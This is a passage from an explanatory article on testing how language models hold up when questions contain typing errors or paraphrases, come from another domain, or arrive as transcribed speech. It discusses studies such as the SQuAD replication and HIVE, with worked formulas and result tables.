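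Automatic filters can miss such changes. Mille and colleagues machine-translated English inputs into German and back, and rejected any result whose length had changed by more than 35 percent. Dropping "without a fee" shortens the question above by 34 percent, so the shortened version would have passed.

Numbers are especially risky because almost any string of digits is a valid number. The 4 key is next to the 5 key, so a simulated typo could turn "40 pounds" into "50 pounds". If the tester kept 65 as the correct answer, a model that added correctly and answered 75 would be marked wrong.

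In a recent experiment, altering the questions probably changed some of the correct answers. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, altered one letter or digit in some of the words of a question, either replacing it with a neighbouring key or swapping it with the next character. They looked at school maths problems from the GSM8K dataset that four open models had answered correctly before any characters were swapped. When a swap hit a number, 77 percent of the answers became wrong, compared with 33 percent when it did not. Zhu and colleagues note that an altered number is still a valid number and that no corrector could recover the original. Some of the "wrong" answers may therefore have been right for the altered question, but the models also made many mistakes when the numbers were intact.

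*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) took more care over this, keeping typing errors out of equations and then checking four risky kinds of edit: typing errors, deleted function words, merged words and split words. A language model compared 2,400 altered questions with their originals and found that only five had lost or changed something needed for the answer. In some of these, the edit had broken up a phrase such as "greater than" or deleted a word such as "of" between two quantities.

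That may be too optimistic. Three experts also judged a smaller sample, and the language model's judgments matched theirs on 94 percent of it. Since the language model flagged hardly any failures, the experts probably saw a problem in most of the remaining 6 percent. Losses of a few percentage points could then come partly from damaged questions.

Paraphrases are harder to check because meaning can shift by degrees. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) give the example of a patient's "somewhat intense" ache becoming "fairly intense". They warn that no rewording of a medical case is guaranteed to keep its meaning, since even a small change can affect the emphasis or the plausible diagnoses.

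### Recent models under typing errors and paraphrase

Romanou and colleagues tested two commercial models from 2025 and several open ones on six multiple-choice tests, including tests of school science, logic and graduate-level knowledge. In the misspelled version, each word had a 50 percent chance of containing a typing error, a much higher rate than most people's. For the paraphrases, GPT-4o reworded each question in three ways. The table gives accuracy averaged over the six tests, with no worked examples in the prompt.

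| Model | Original, % correct | Typing errors, % correct | Lowest of three paraphrases, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6 | 74.4 | 78.3 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 74.0 | 64.7 | 68.3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.5 | 74.0 | 81.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4 | 58.9 | 65.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5 | 34.2 | 45.3 |

Typing errors hurt every model's performance, while paraphrasing made little difference to most models and helped the smallest. Romanou and colleagues suggest that a language model's paraphrases may be easier to understand than the originals because they standardise the wording. By contrast, *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that most models scored lower on paraphrased versions of six benchmarks.

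Romanou and colleagues also split the variation in a model's scores into differences in difficulty between questions and differences between versions of the same question, where the model answers some versions correctly and others incorrectly. Differences between versions made up about half of the variation for most open models and more than a quarter for the two commercial ones. This does not mean that half the answers changed. In the invented example with three questions, differences between versions make up 86 percent of the variation, although the model answers seven of the nine versions correctly. The share is high because the model answers every question correctly in at least one version, so the questions differ little in difficulty.

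Zhu and colleagues used a lower rate of typing errors, altering 10 percent of the words by replacing letters with those on neighbouring keys. They tested GPT-5.4 on 100 questions from each of four reasoning tests. Its average accuracy fell from 90.8 to 81.5 percent with its reasoning mode off, and from 90.5 to 75.8 percent with reasoning set to high. Reasoning did not protect the model here. It is less certain that reasoning made the drop worse, because each average has a standard error of about two points and the difference between the two settings could be partly chance.

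They tested the open models more thoroughly, with 1,000 questions per test and three random seeds. Qwen3.5 9B scored 84.5 percent on the original GSM8K problems, 70.6 percent with wrong keys and 56.9 percent with swapped letters. Inserting fillers such as "um" hardly mattered, and the score stayed at 84.0. (Fillers are only one feature of speech, so this says little about real transcripts.)

The sizes of these losses are uncertain, however, because two experiments gave results that are hard to reconcile. When Zhu and colleagues swapped letters in 10 percent of the words, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 69.8 to 42.0 percent. In a second experiment with the same model and rate, on 500 GSM8K problems, accuracy fell only from 69.4 to 68.2 percent.

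Typing errors lower models' scores in other languages too. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) describes a program that simulates typing errors on the keyboards of different languages. People judged whether these errors looked realistic. The errors lowered the scores of 18 open models, especially on tasks that involved generating text or reasoning, and larger models were not reliably more robust.

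### How much answers vary when nothing has changed

A model may give different answers to exactly the same question. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls this prediction noise and distinguishes it from data noise, which arises because a test contains only a sample of the possible questions. Prediction noise can make a model look sensitive to an alteration that has no effect. It can also lower a worst-case score, because the worst of several answers is often wrong even when all versions of the question are identical.

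Romanou and colleagues ran each version once, so they could not separate prediction noise from the effect of the edits. Claude's scores changed by less than half a point under paraphrase, which might be noise. They report that a single kind of edit changed the ranking of the six open models in 63 percent of cases, but noise could have caused some of those changes by reordering models with similar scores.

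Sensitivity to wording is easy to mistake for gender bias. Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9 percent of its answers. When they left the gender alone and paraphrased a single sentence, the model changed 14.1 percent of its answers, and the difference between the two rates was not statistically significant. Both rates include answers that changed from wrong to right, so they don't measure lost accuracy.

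The amount of rewording also affects how many answers change. When Yang and colleagues had a language model reword 5 percent of the text in a set of medical cases, Llama 3.1 8B changed 6 percent of its answers about whether the patient could manage at home. With 60 percent reworded, it changed 14 percent. They therefore recommend comparing the effect of an edit with that of a paraphrase that changes about as much text.

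To measure prediction noise, they used 100 of these cases, each with three yes-or-no questions about treatment. For each question, they sampled ten answers to the original case and ten to each altered version from each of two Llama 3.1 models, with some randomness allowed. Removing all references to the patient's gender had no detectable effect beyond prediction noise on either model. Even so, the smaller model's twenty answers before and after this change were not all the same in 10 to 78 of the 100 cases, depending on the question. For the larger model, the range was 7 to 19.

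Yang and colleagues tried four alterations in all, which gave 24 combinations of alteration, question and model. In 14 of these, the answers changed by more than prediction noise could explain. Only two of those 14 changes were also larger than the change from a matched paraphrase. Both occurred when the smaller model was given more expressive language, with exclamations and words like "really".

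## Domain shift: the same task on text from another source

A program that adds typing errors to the bank's test messages leaves their topics and authors unchanged. To measure how well a model performs on text that other people wrote for other reasons, the tester has to collect such text, keep the task the same and compare the scores. Researchers call the difference between the two sources a domain shift.

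### What counts as a domain

Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, define a domain D as a joint distribution P_D(X, Y) over inputs and answers. A domain shift is a move from a source domain to a target domain with a different joint distribution. Ramponi and Plank (2020), in *Neural Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in NLP*, use the narrower definition that Tamang and colleagues also describe, in which a domain covers only the distribution of inputs and the answers belong to the task. Suppose two banks receive the same messages, but one files messages about reversed top-ups under "failed top-up" and the other doesn't. The banks have the same domain but different tasks under the narrower definition, and different domains under the joint one.

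The joint definition suits robustness testing because an error rate depends on the answer key as well as the inputs. But it makes "domain" another word for "distribution". Under that definition, the bank's messages from March and April would be two domains if the mix of problems had changed at all, and hardly anyone uses the word that way.

Ramponi and Plank find no common ground on what "domain" means. In practice, they say, a domain is usually whatever a given dataset contains, and it may reflect topic, style, genre or register. *What to do about non-standard (or non-canonical) language in NLP* (2016) cites one group of researchers who traced domain differences mostly to vocabulary, and another author who meant style, genre and medium. *Domain Adaptation and Multi-Domain Adaptation for Neural Machine Translation* (2021) separates the source of a text from its topic and its genre. These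 three are hard to tell apart in collected text because they usually change together, along with the date and the kind of person writing.

A patient might write on a health forum, "been on metformin 2 wks and my stomach is a mess, does it settle??" A medical journal article about the drug's side effects shares the post's subject but little else. Researchers wrote the article, editors corrected it, and it reports on hundreds of patients. The post belongs with the article if domains are topics, but with other forum posts, including those about football, if domains are sources. Under the joint definition, forum posts and journal articles have different distributions, but so do two medical journals. So a claim that a model is "robust in the medical domain" doesn't establish whether the model can handle questions from a hospital's patients.

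The correct answers may also differ between sources. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025) contrasts patients' questions, which are often brief, in lay terms and missing important clinical facts, with medical exam questions, which include all the necessary information and have one right answer. The best reply to a patient may be a follow-up question, but multiple-choice exams don't allow for that.

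People also find it hard to recognise a domain from the text alone. In *Can Humans Identify Domains?*, Barrett, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2024) hired 12 annotators to label about 9,100 sentences from 11 kinds of source, such as fiction, interviews and textbooks, with three annotators per sentence. Their agreement on genre, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.53 on single sentences and 0.66 on five-sentence passages. A majority of the annotators named the true source for 68 percent of the sentences and 81 percent of the passages. All three annotators took "Is that all that's left?", a line from a work of fiction, for conversation. A tester who wants to report results by source should therefore record the source when collecting the text.

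It helps to label topic and source separately. *Organize the Web* (2025) does this for web pages, with 24 topic categories and 24 format categories, where format covers style, intent and venue. A forum post and a journal article on the same subject would then share a topic label but have different format labels.

Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, found that within medicine, changing the topic of the questions harmed linear probes less than changing their style or source. These probes are simple classifiers that use a language model's internal activations to predict whether a proposed answer is correct. The study measured them by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. Moving to other medical specialties lowered AUROC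 by about 0.03, and rewriting the questions in other styles lowered it by about 0.10. Moving to two other collections of medical exam questions lowered it by 0.12 and 0.21, and differences in question format did not explain the 0.21 drop. The study tested probes on four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, and the models' own answers might follow a different pattern.

### The SQuAD replication

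A tester can attribute a drop in performance to the source of the text only if everything else about the test stays the same. Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, came unusually close to this with SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset. Each SQuAD example has a Wikipedia passage, a question about it, and an answer that is a stretch of words from the passage.

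They built four new test sets of about 8,000 to 10,000 questions each, using passages from other Wikipedia articles, *New York Times* articles from 2015, Reddit posts from January 2016, and Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products. They used Wikipedia text from around June 2016, when SQuAD came out, and sampled passages to match the character lengths of the originals. They hired crowdworkers through the same marketplace as SQuAD's creators, with the same instructions, qualifications, time per passage and inflation-adjusted pay. For each passage, one worker wrote and answered up to five questions, and at least two others also answered each question.

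Most comparisons between datasets control less well for differences other than the source of the text. Miller and colleagues note that people score 10 points lower on NewsQA, another set of questions about news articles, than on SQuAD. The two datasets differ in both their passages and how their creators collected the questions, so we couldn't use a model's lower score on NewsQA to judge how well it handles news.

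The scores are F1 scores, which give partial credit for overlapping words. Suppose the correct answer is "the plastic lid" and a model answers "plastic lid of the pan". The scoring program ignores articles and punctuation, which leaves two words in the correct answer and four in the model's. Two of the model's four words are right, so precision is 0.5. It found both of the words it needed, so recall is 1. F1 is their harmonic mean:

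F1 = 2 × 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 + 1) = 0.67.

If workers gave several answers to a question, the program uses the one that matches best. It then averages the scores over all questions. The figures below are these averages multiplied by 100.

A lower score on a new test can have three causes. Write R̂_old(f) and R̂_new(f) for the average loss on the old and new test questions, with 1 − F1 as the loss, and R_P(f) and R_Q(f) for the expected losses on the two distributions. Then

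R̂_new(f) − R̂_old(f) = [R_P(f) − R̂_old(f)] + [R_Q(f) − R_P(f)] + [R̂_new(f) − R_Q(f)].

The first bracket is the adaptivity gap. Researchers had chosen and tuned models partly by their scores on the old test, which could have inflated those scores. The second is the distribution gap, which a robustness test is meant to measure. The third is the generalisation gap, which varies with the questions sampled for the new test. This gap is small with thousands of questions. The confidence intervals on the new Wikipedia set, for example, were about ±0.6 points.

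The new Wikipedia set was meant to separate the first two causes. Its questions come from nearly the same distribution as the old ones, so the distribution gap should be close to zero, and a large drop would have suggested that researchers had overfitted their models to the old test. Over 100 models from the SQuAD leaderboard lost only 1.5 points on average. The best one, XLNet, lost 2.7, but so did the human readers, who had not been tuned to the old test, so the new questions were probably slightly harder.

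| Source of the new passages | Models, average drop in F1 | Humans, drop in F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| *New York Times* | 3.8 | 0.1 |
| Reddit | 14.0 | 2.9 |
| Amazon | 17.4 | 3.0 |

The humans were the researchers themselves, who practised on 500 training questions and then answered about 1,000 from each set. Measured against the new Wikipedia set, which the same procedure produced, the human drops on Reddit and Amazon shrink to 0.2 and 0.3 points, but the models' average drops are still 12.5 and 15.9. The passages therefore contained enough information for a careful reader to answer the questions, and the models failed to use it.

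Miller and colleagues could not explain why scores fell. To test whether the Reddit questions called for more answers of the kinds models find difficult, they reweighted each model's original scores for each kind of answer by how often that kind occurred in the Reddit set. This predicted a loss of 2 to 3 points, but the actual loss was 14. Differences in sentence structure predicted a loss of 1.9 points. Removing malformed questions from the Amazon set didn't raise the scores. Some of the Reddit drop may be due to style, but Reddit posts also differ from encyclopedia articles in topic, author and purpose, and the experiment changed all of these together.

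The matched procedure also limits what the target distribution represents. Crowdworkers wrote each Amazon question after reading a review that contains the answer. A shopper might ask whether a pan works on an induction hob when no reviewer has mentioned it. The experiment therefore measured performance on SQuAD-style questions about reviews, which may be easier than the questions shoppers have.

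These models date from 2020 or earlier, and their developers trained them specifically for SQuAD, so the sizes of the drops are weak evidence about current systems. Models that scored higher on the old test also tended to score higher on the new ones, although XLNet fell from first place to fifth on the Amazon test.

Other changes of source lowered scores much less, even then. In *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) built a benchmark from seven datasets. They split some by recorded details, such as the type of restaurant under review, and paired others, such as short reviews by film critics with long ones by ordinary viewers. On a test of whether two sentences mean similar things, an LSTM, an older kind of network, lost more than 35 percent of its score on the new source, while RoBERTa, first trained on a large body of general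 text, gained slightly. Larger versions of the same model did not have smaller gaps between sources, but more varied training text seemed to help.

After training on transcribed phone calls, BERT judged whether one sentence follows from another with 81.4 percent accuracy on phone calls and 82.3 percent on letters. The lack of a drop could mean that BERT is robust to the change of source, or that letters are easier. A model trained on letters might have scored 90 percent on them.

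### Source drop and target drop

Calderon and colleagues separate these possibilities by training a second model on the target. Let SS be the score of a model trained and tested on the source, ST the score of that model on the target, and TT the score of a model trained and tested on the target. Then

source drop = SS − ST

target drop = TT − ST

source drop = target drop + (SS − TT).

The last term, SS − TT, is positive if the target is harder even for a model trained on it.

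Calderon and colleagues illustrate this with invented scores, which we can apply to the bank. The task is to decide whether a message needs a reply within the hour. A model trained on bank messages scores 90 on bank messages and 75 on questions to a medical help line, a source drop of 15 points. If a model trained on help-line questions scores 70 on them, the target drop is −5. The help-line questions are 20 points harder than the bank messages, and the bank model does better on them than the help-line model, perhaps because the bank's training labels were cleaner. If the help-line model had scored 80, the source drop would still be 15, but 5 of those points would be due to training on bank messages rather than help-line questions.

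The two drops are useful for different decisions. The source drop measures how much the bank's own test would overstate the model's performance on the help line. The target drop estimates how much the help line could gain by labelling its own questions and training on them. In the first case, that estimated gain is zero. To decide whether the model is good enough to use, the help line needs ST itself, the score of 75.

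*Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) trained detectors of machine-written text on one dataset, PAN CLEF, and tested them on a more varied one, COLING. One detector scored 96.94 on PAN CLEF but 67.23 on COLING, a source drop of nearly 30 points. Detectors trained on COLING reached only about 80 there, so the target drop was about 13 points, and the rest of the source drop came from COLING being harder. The detectors trained on COLING scored between 78 and 83 on PAN CLEF, about as well as on COLING, so they had little or no source drop. They still had a target drop of at least 12 points, because detectors trained on PAN CLEF scored above 95 there.

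Calderon and colleagues measured over 14,000 shifts across 21 models and seven tasks. They fine-tuned (further trained) smaller models on labelled examples from one domain. They instead gave large language models four worked examples in the prompt, so for these models a domain shift meant that the examples came from a different domain than the question. The table gives average F1 scores on the same test examples for GPT-4 and the best fine-tuned model on each task.

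| Task | Fine-tuned, same domain | Fine-tuned, other domain | GPT-4, same domain | GPT-4, other domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a review positive? | 95.5 | 91.7 | 95.2 | 94.7 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 91.0 | 89.0 | 87.0 | 86.0 |
| What does a reviewer think of each feature? | 74.4 | 47.2 | 51.0 | 47.9 |
| Questions about Wikipedia passages | 83.7 | 83.5 | 71.0 | 71.1 |

GPT-4's drops are smaller than or similar to those of the fine-tuned models, but it is clearly better in the other domain only on the first task. On the third task, the fine-tuned model drops 27.2 points and GPT-4 drops 3.1, but this difference is almost entirely due to GPT-4's lower score in the same domain. The two models score nearly the same in the other domain, and neither does well there.

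The domains in the last row are subject areas within Wikipedia, such as history and technology. The tiny drops there are therefore consistent with the far larger ones in the SQuAD replication, which changed the source as well. As with the medical probes, a new topic in the same kind of text seems to be a mild shift.

Harder targets can also explain some alarming results. GPT-4's largest source drop on the third task was 28.9 points, while its largest target drop on any pair of domains was 6.9, so at least 22 points of that source drop must come from the target being harder. Calderon and colleagues argue that studies exaggerate the problem when they pick especially hard test sets and report only the source drop.

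### Passages that changed after training

A change of date is easier to isolate than a change of source, because Wikipedia keeps old versions of its articles. In *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models*, Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025) looked for shifts over time in the passages a model reads, rather than in the prompts users send, as Seegmiller and Preum did. They took six question-answering datasets based on Wikipedia, including two versions of SQuAD, and collected later, human-edited versions of the passages. They also checked whether the edited passages still contained the answers.

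They tested eight language models with public training data. For each passage, they searched a model's training data for Wikipedia text under the same title and computed how similar in meaning the closest match was. They sorted the passages into ten groups by similarity and compared accuracy across the groups, leaving out questions that the model could answer without the passage.

Accuracy generally fell as the passages became less similar to the training version. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, OLMo 2 7B answered 71.1 percent correctly in the most similar group and 12.5 percent in the least similar. People's accuracy did not consistently decline on the four datasets where Wu and colleagues tested them, which suggests that the edits had not made the questions unanswerable.

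A score of 12.5 percent is surprising because guessing should get half of all yes-or-no questions right. The exclusion rule probably explains some of this. It drops every question the model answers correctly without the passage, leaving only those it first got wrong. A model that ignored the passage and repeated its first answers would score close to zero. The low score may mean that the model relied on what it had learned in training when the passage was unfamiliar. If so, the score is a poor estimate of how often the model would be wrong on an ordinary mix of questions.

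The decline on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several passages, was about a third as steep as on BoolQ. Wu and colleagues suggest that tasks needing more reasoning depend less on familiar wording. They tested models with 1 to 13 billion parameters and could not include the leading commercial models, whose training data are secret.

### Which gaps have narrowed

The gap has nearly closed for judging whether a review is positive, and it was already small for sentence inference and for new topics within Wikipedia. It remains large for picking out names and technical terms in specialist text, and for detecting machine-written text. The evidence is unclear for reading comprehension across sources. The most direct check would be to run current models on Miller's four test sets, but these have been public since 2020 and may be in their training data.

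Large language models also make the gap harder to define. Without worked examples or further training, the same model produces SS, ST and TT, so the target drop is always zero and the source drop is just the difference between the model's scores on two datasets. In this setting, *The Million-Label NER* (2026) tested models for finding names and terms on 19 datasets. They scored 76.6 to 80.0 on WikiNeural but 10.6 to 15.0 on HarveyNER. The paper attributes low scores like these to the inherent difficulty of the task. That may be right, but checking it would require a model trained on HarveyNER.

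Training on the target helped a lot where researchers tried it. In *A Unified Biomedical Named Entity Recognition Framework with Large Language Models* (2025), four language models scored poorly on biomedical terms in Chinese and English until they were trained further on labelled examples. *Inference Gap in Domain Expertise and Machine Intelligence in Named Entity Recognition* (2025) compared how well models found mentions of clinical and social harm in social media posts about opioid use. Large language models did worse than smaller models trained for the task.

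Some of what a model learns from such training may be the dataset's conventions. In the biomedical study, 65.2 percent of the best model's errors on the Chinese data involved where a term begins or ends, and about half of those were within two tokens (words or pieces of words). That model had only 9 billion parameters, and the strongest current systems may have more medical knowledge. But without being given the convention, they still could not reliably predict whether the annotators counted "severe" as part of "severe chest pain".

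Detectors of machine-written text lose more performance on a new domain than on a new generator. In *DetectRL-X* (2026), the performance of detectors based on neural networks fell by an average of 2.95 percent when the domain changed and 0.78 percent when the generator changed. On a harder version of the task with three possible labels, a strong detector's performance fell by 18.2 percent on a new domain and 4.9 percent on a new generator.

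The apparent size of the loss from domain shift also depends on the measure. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) held out each of ten domains in turn and trained a detector on the other nine. The loss looked much worse when the detector could wrongly flag only 1 percent of human texts than it did in AUROC. A school that wants to avoid accusing honest students would care more about performance under the 1 percent limit. The detector's confidence would not have warned the school of the loss, because the detector gave 99.4 percent of the texts from the held-out domains a probability of being AI-generated of either at most 5 percent or at least 95 percent.

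## Shifts in writing style: speech, social media and dialect

A change of style can leave the content of a message the same, whereas a change of domain usually brings new content along with new wording. Testers can therefore use changes of style to measure how much the wording alone matters. For example, a customer who phones the bank about a failed top-up wants the same thing as one who writes, so both requests should get the same label. But whether the label stays the same depends on the task. "Great, another failed top-up" and "My top-up has failed again" both belong under failed top-ups, but a sarcasm detector should label them differently.

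### Background features and features that determine the answer

Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, divide the features of a text into two groups. Semantic features help to determine the answer, as "best" or "beautifully" does when the task is to decide whether a review is positive. Background features, such as formality or the choice between "movie" and "book", don't. Write φ_s for the semantic features of a text x and φ_b for its background features. Arora and colleagues assume that the two groups are independent of each other and that the background features are independent of the answer y:

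p(x) = p(φ_s) · p(φ_b)

p(φ_b | y) = p(φ_b).

A background shift, such as a move from news to tweets, mainly changes the distribution of φ_b. A semantic shift mainly changes the distribution of φ_s, for instance when a flight-booking system receives a request for meal vouchers.

If the two groups are also independent among texts with the same answer, Bayes' rule gives

p(y | x) ∝ p(φ_s | y) · p(φ_b | y) · p(y) ∝ p(φ_s | y) · p(y).

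The background features cancel because p(φ_b | y) is the same for every answer. A perfect classifier would make the same prediction for a chat message and a phone transcript with the same semantic features, so we could attribute any loss of accuracy to the model.

Sarcasm violates the condition about texts with the same answer. Here is an invented example in which the task is to decide whether a customer is satisfied. Half the messages contain "great" and half contain "awful". One in five of each also contains an eye-roll emoji, which reverses the meaning. The emoji is independent of the word, and it appears in 20 percent of the messages from satisfied customers and 20 percent of those from dissatisfied ones. Both of the assumptions above therefore hold, yet nobody can tell what "great" means without checking for the emoji. A classifier that ignores the emoji gets 80 percent of the messages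 right. On a social media site where 40 percent of messages contain it, the same classifier gets 60 percent right. (Real customers rarely write "awful" to mean "great", so the emoji would also be more common among complaints, and the second assumption would fail too.)

Current small models perform poorly on sarcasm. *DiaLLM* (Painter, Srirag and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on BESSTIE, a benchmark of British, Indian and Australian English. The models scored 85 to 87 percent on sentiment but only 34 to 38 percent on sarcasm. The two tasks may differ in other ways, so we can't attribute the whole gap to tone.

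Emphasis can also carry meaning. "I didn't authorise *that* payment" suggests that the customer did authorise another one, but a plain transcript loses the stress on "that". Dialect can mislead a toxicity classifier. An Australian who calls a friend "a cheeky bugger" is probably being affectionate, but a classifier might flag the swear word. Painter and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues as evidence that toxicity classifiers flag dialect text disproportionately often. If the people who label a test set don't know the dialect either, the labels will contain the same mistake and the test won't reveal it.

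Whether a feature is background or helps determine the answer depends on the task. Hesitations are irrelevant when a model sorts calls by topic, but they are evidence when it estimates how sure a caller is.

How easily a shift can be detected is a poor guide to how much accuracy a model will lose, even when the shift is mainly in the background. Arora and colleagues trained a classifier on short film reviews and tested it on Yelp reviews of businesses. Its accuracy rose slightly, from 93.8 to 94.4 percent, although the probabilities a language model assigned to the text separated the two collections almost perfectly. The separation was nearly as clear between SNLI and RTE, two datasets that test whether one sentence follows from another, but the accuracy of a classifier trained on SNLI fell from 90.1 percent on SNLI to 67.5 percent on RTE. Topic and style changed together in both cases, so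 neither result isolates the effect of style.

### Two versions of the same content

We can't tell from the SQuAD replication how much of the 14-point drop on Reddit came from style. Choosing posts on the same subjects as the Wikipedia articles would help, but the writers and their purposes would still differ.

A paired design avoids the problem by expressing each piece of content in two styles. Let a_i be 1 if the model answers the plain version of question i correctly and 0 otherwise, and let b_i be the same for the other version. The effect of the style is

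(1/n) Σ_i (b_i − a_i).

Topic and difficulty cancel out because every question appears in both styles. Pairing also makes the estimate more precise. Suppose a model answers 140 of 200 questions correctly in the plain style and 130 in the other style. Between the two, 16 answers change from right to wrong and 6 from wrong to right. The drop of 5 percentage points has a standard error of about 2.3 points. With two separate samples of 200 questions and the same scores, the standard error would be about 4.7 points, and chance could easily explain the drop.

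Researchers make such pairs by asking people to say a given sentence in their own dialect, deleting the hesitations from a transcript of a real conversation, or having a program rewrite a question. In each case, they need to check that the content has stayed the same. Like other altered tests, the pairs keep the content of their source, so a paired test made from written messages leaves out any difference between what callers ask about and what people write about.

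### From a phone call to a transcript

The text that a model receives from a phone call can differ from a typed message in many ways:

- It may contain fillers such as "um" and "you know".
- Callers repeat themselves, abandon sentences and correct themselves, as in "from my savings, no, sorry, my current account".
- Spoken clauses often run on, and the transcription software has to guess the punctuation and capital letters or leave them out.
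- The software mishears words, especially names and words that sound alike.
- Tone, stress and the length of pauses are usually missing.
- Some dictation software uses a language model to rewrite what the speaker said.

In *The Role of Disfluencies in Speech Translation*, Züfle, Teleki and colleagues (2026) show how much the result depends on the transcription software. They used 80 excerpts from Switchboard, a collection of spontaneous English phone conversations. Its transcripts mark disfluencies, meaning fillers, discourse markers such as "you know", false starts and self-corrections. They deleted the marked words to get a fluent version of each full transcript.

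They ran two speech recognisers on the recordings and measured the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the reference transcript. Canary's error rate was 15.7 percent against the full transcripts and 25.0 percent against the fluent ones. Whisper's rates were 20.3 and 22.3 percent. Canary therefore kept more of the disfluencies. Switching from Canary to Whisper would change the style of a bank's transcripts even if its callers spoke as before.

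Deleting disfluencies may be harmless when the task is to identify what a caller wants, but it can affect how people judge a caller's feelings. Züfle, Teleki and colleagues asked 18 people to rate the emotions in the Switchboard excerpts from 0 to 5. Each person received a given excerpt in only one form, as audio, the full transcript or the fluent transcript. Average ratings were slightly higher on the fluent transcripts than on the full ones, by 0.29 points for sadness and 0.21 points for fear. But when the researchers sorted the emotions into negative, neutral and positive, 39 percent were negative for the full transcripts and only 34 percent for the fluent ones. The experiment gives some reason to doubt that removing disfluencies preserves emotion labels, but it doesn't establish the direction of the bias.

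To find out which disfluencies make translation harder, researchers put each type back into fluent transcripts and had four language models translate the text into eight languages. Fillers and discourse markers had no measurable effect on estimated translation quality. False starts and self-corrections lowered it by about 3 to 4 points, whether or not other disfluencies were present. These estimates came from COMET-Kiwi, a model trained mostly on fluent text, so part of the drop could reflect scoring errors on text with false starts rather than worse translations.

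### HIVE: written questions turned into speech

*Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?* (Hu, Segura and colleagues, 2026) tested many more questions, but with artificial speech. Its program, HIVE (Human Input-Variation Engine), can alter a written question in 17 ways. Eleven imitate spoken input and six imitate typing errors.

For the spoken versions, the language model Qwen2.5-7B rewrote each question as casual talk, with about eight fillers, or in the style of a prepared talk. Language models also cleaned up speech the way dictation software might, by compressing it into textbook form or by tightening the wording while keeping the clauses in order. The other changes used simple rules. One rule deleted the fillers from the casual version, and others changed a single feature of the written question, for example by adding fillers or removing capital letters and punctuation.

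Hu and colleagues tested five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on the original and altered questions. The questions came from six benchmarks: three of school arithmetic, one of Python programming and two with multiple-choice questions. They used 164 questions from the programming benchmark and 200 from each of the others. They repeated the tests with five random seeds and scored about 550,000 answers in total.

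To combine the benchmarks, they divided the accuracy on the altered questions by the accuracy on the originals. If r₁ to r₆ are the six ratios, the relative change is their geometric mean minus 1:

(r₁ · r₂ · r₃ · r₄ · r₅ · r₆)^(1/6) − 1.

They also had a language model judge whether each altered question kept its original meaning, and recalculated the change without the questions that failed this check.

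| Alteration | All questions, % change | Same meaning, % change |
|---|---|---|
| **Voice** | | |
| Speech compressed into textbook form | −24.1 | −14.9 |
| Speech tightened by Llama | −8.1 | −6.4 |
| Casual talk with fillers deleted | −7.6 | −6.7 |
| Casual talk | −7.4 | −7.0 |
| Speech tightened by Qwen | −7.0 | −5.5 |
| Written question with fillers added | −4.4 | −4.3 |
| Prepared talk | −4.1 | −3.7 |
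| No capitals or punctuation | −2.7 | −2.7 |
| Numbers written as words | −2.0 | −0.4 |
| Words replaced by others that sound alike | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Some articles and prepositions dropped | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| **Keyboard** | | |
| Random letter instead of the right one | −5.9 | −5.3 |
| Neighbouring key instead of the right one | −5.0 | −4.6 |
| Two letters swapped | −2.8 | −2.3 |
| Neighbouring key struck as well | −2.1 | −1.9 |
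| Letter doubled | −1.4 | −1.3 |
| Space missing | −0.9 | −0.8 |

Hu and colleagues report an average loss of 9.7 percent for voice and 3.0 percent for keyboard. The voice figure covers only six of the 11 voice alterations, those that turn the whole question into speech or cleaned-up speech. For questions that kept their meaning, the average loss across those six is 7.4 percent. The average across all 11 is 6.2 percent. Compression strongly affects these averages. It also changed the meaning most often, and the judge accepted only 73 percent of the compressed questions.

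The comparison also depends on how many typing errors the program makes. Hu and colleagues varied the share of misspelled words and found that accuracy hardly changed until it reached about 12 percent, then fell quickly. With an error in every word, accuracy fell by 30 points or more on GSM8K, one of the arithmetic benchmarks. So speech did more harm than typing at the error rates they chose, but a user who types badly enough could get better results by speaking.

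### Why deleting the fillers did not help

Adding fillers to a written question lowered accuracy by 2.6 percentage points on average. But deleting them from the casual version didn't raise accuracy. The casual version scored 4.6 points below the original questions with fillers and 4.8 points below without them, and the gap between those two scores could be due to chance. Hu and colleagues conclude that fillers can lower accuracy on their own, but that the structure of casual speech is enough to lower it without them.

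The deletion was mechanical, however, and left fragments such as "in a, month?" Written questions had about two commas on average, while the casual versions had 18, and 8 or 9 remained after the fillers were deleted. A careful human editor would have removed the stray commas and split the long sentences, which might have helped more.

The researchers also read 20 arithmetic questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly in writing but incorrectly as casual talk. None of the mistakes were errors of calculation. In 11 cases, the model attached a fact to the wrong thing or dropped it. For example, one question concerned two DVDs, each of which can be played 1,000 times before it breaks. They had been played 356 and 135 times. From the written version, the model calculated the remaining plays correctly:

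(1000 − 356) + (1000 − 135) = 1509.

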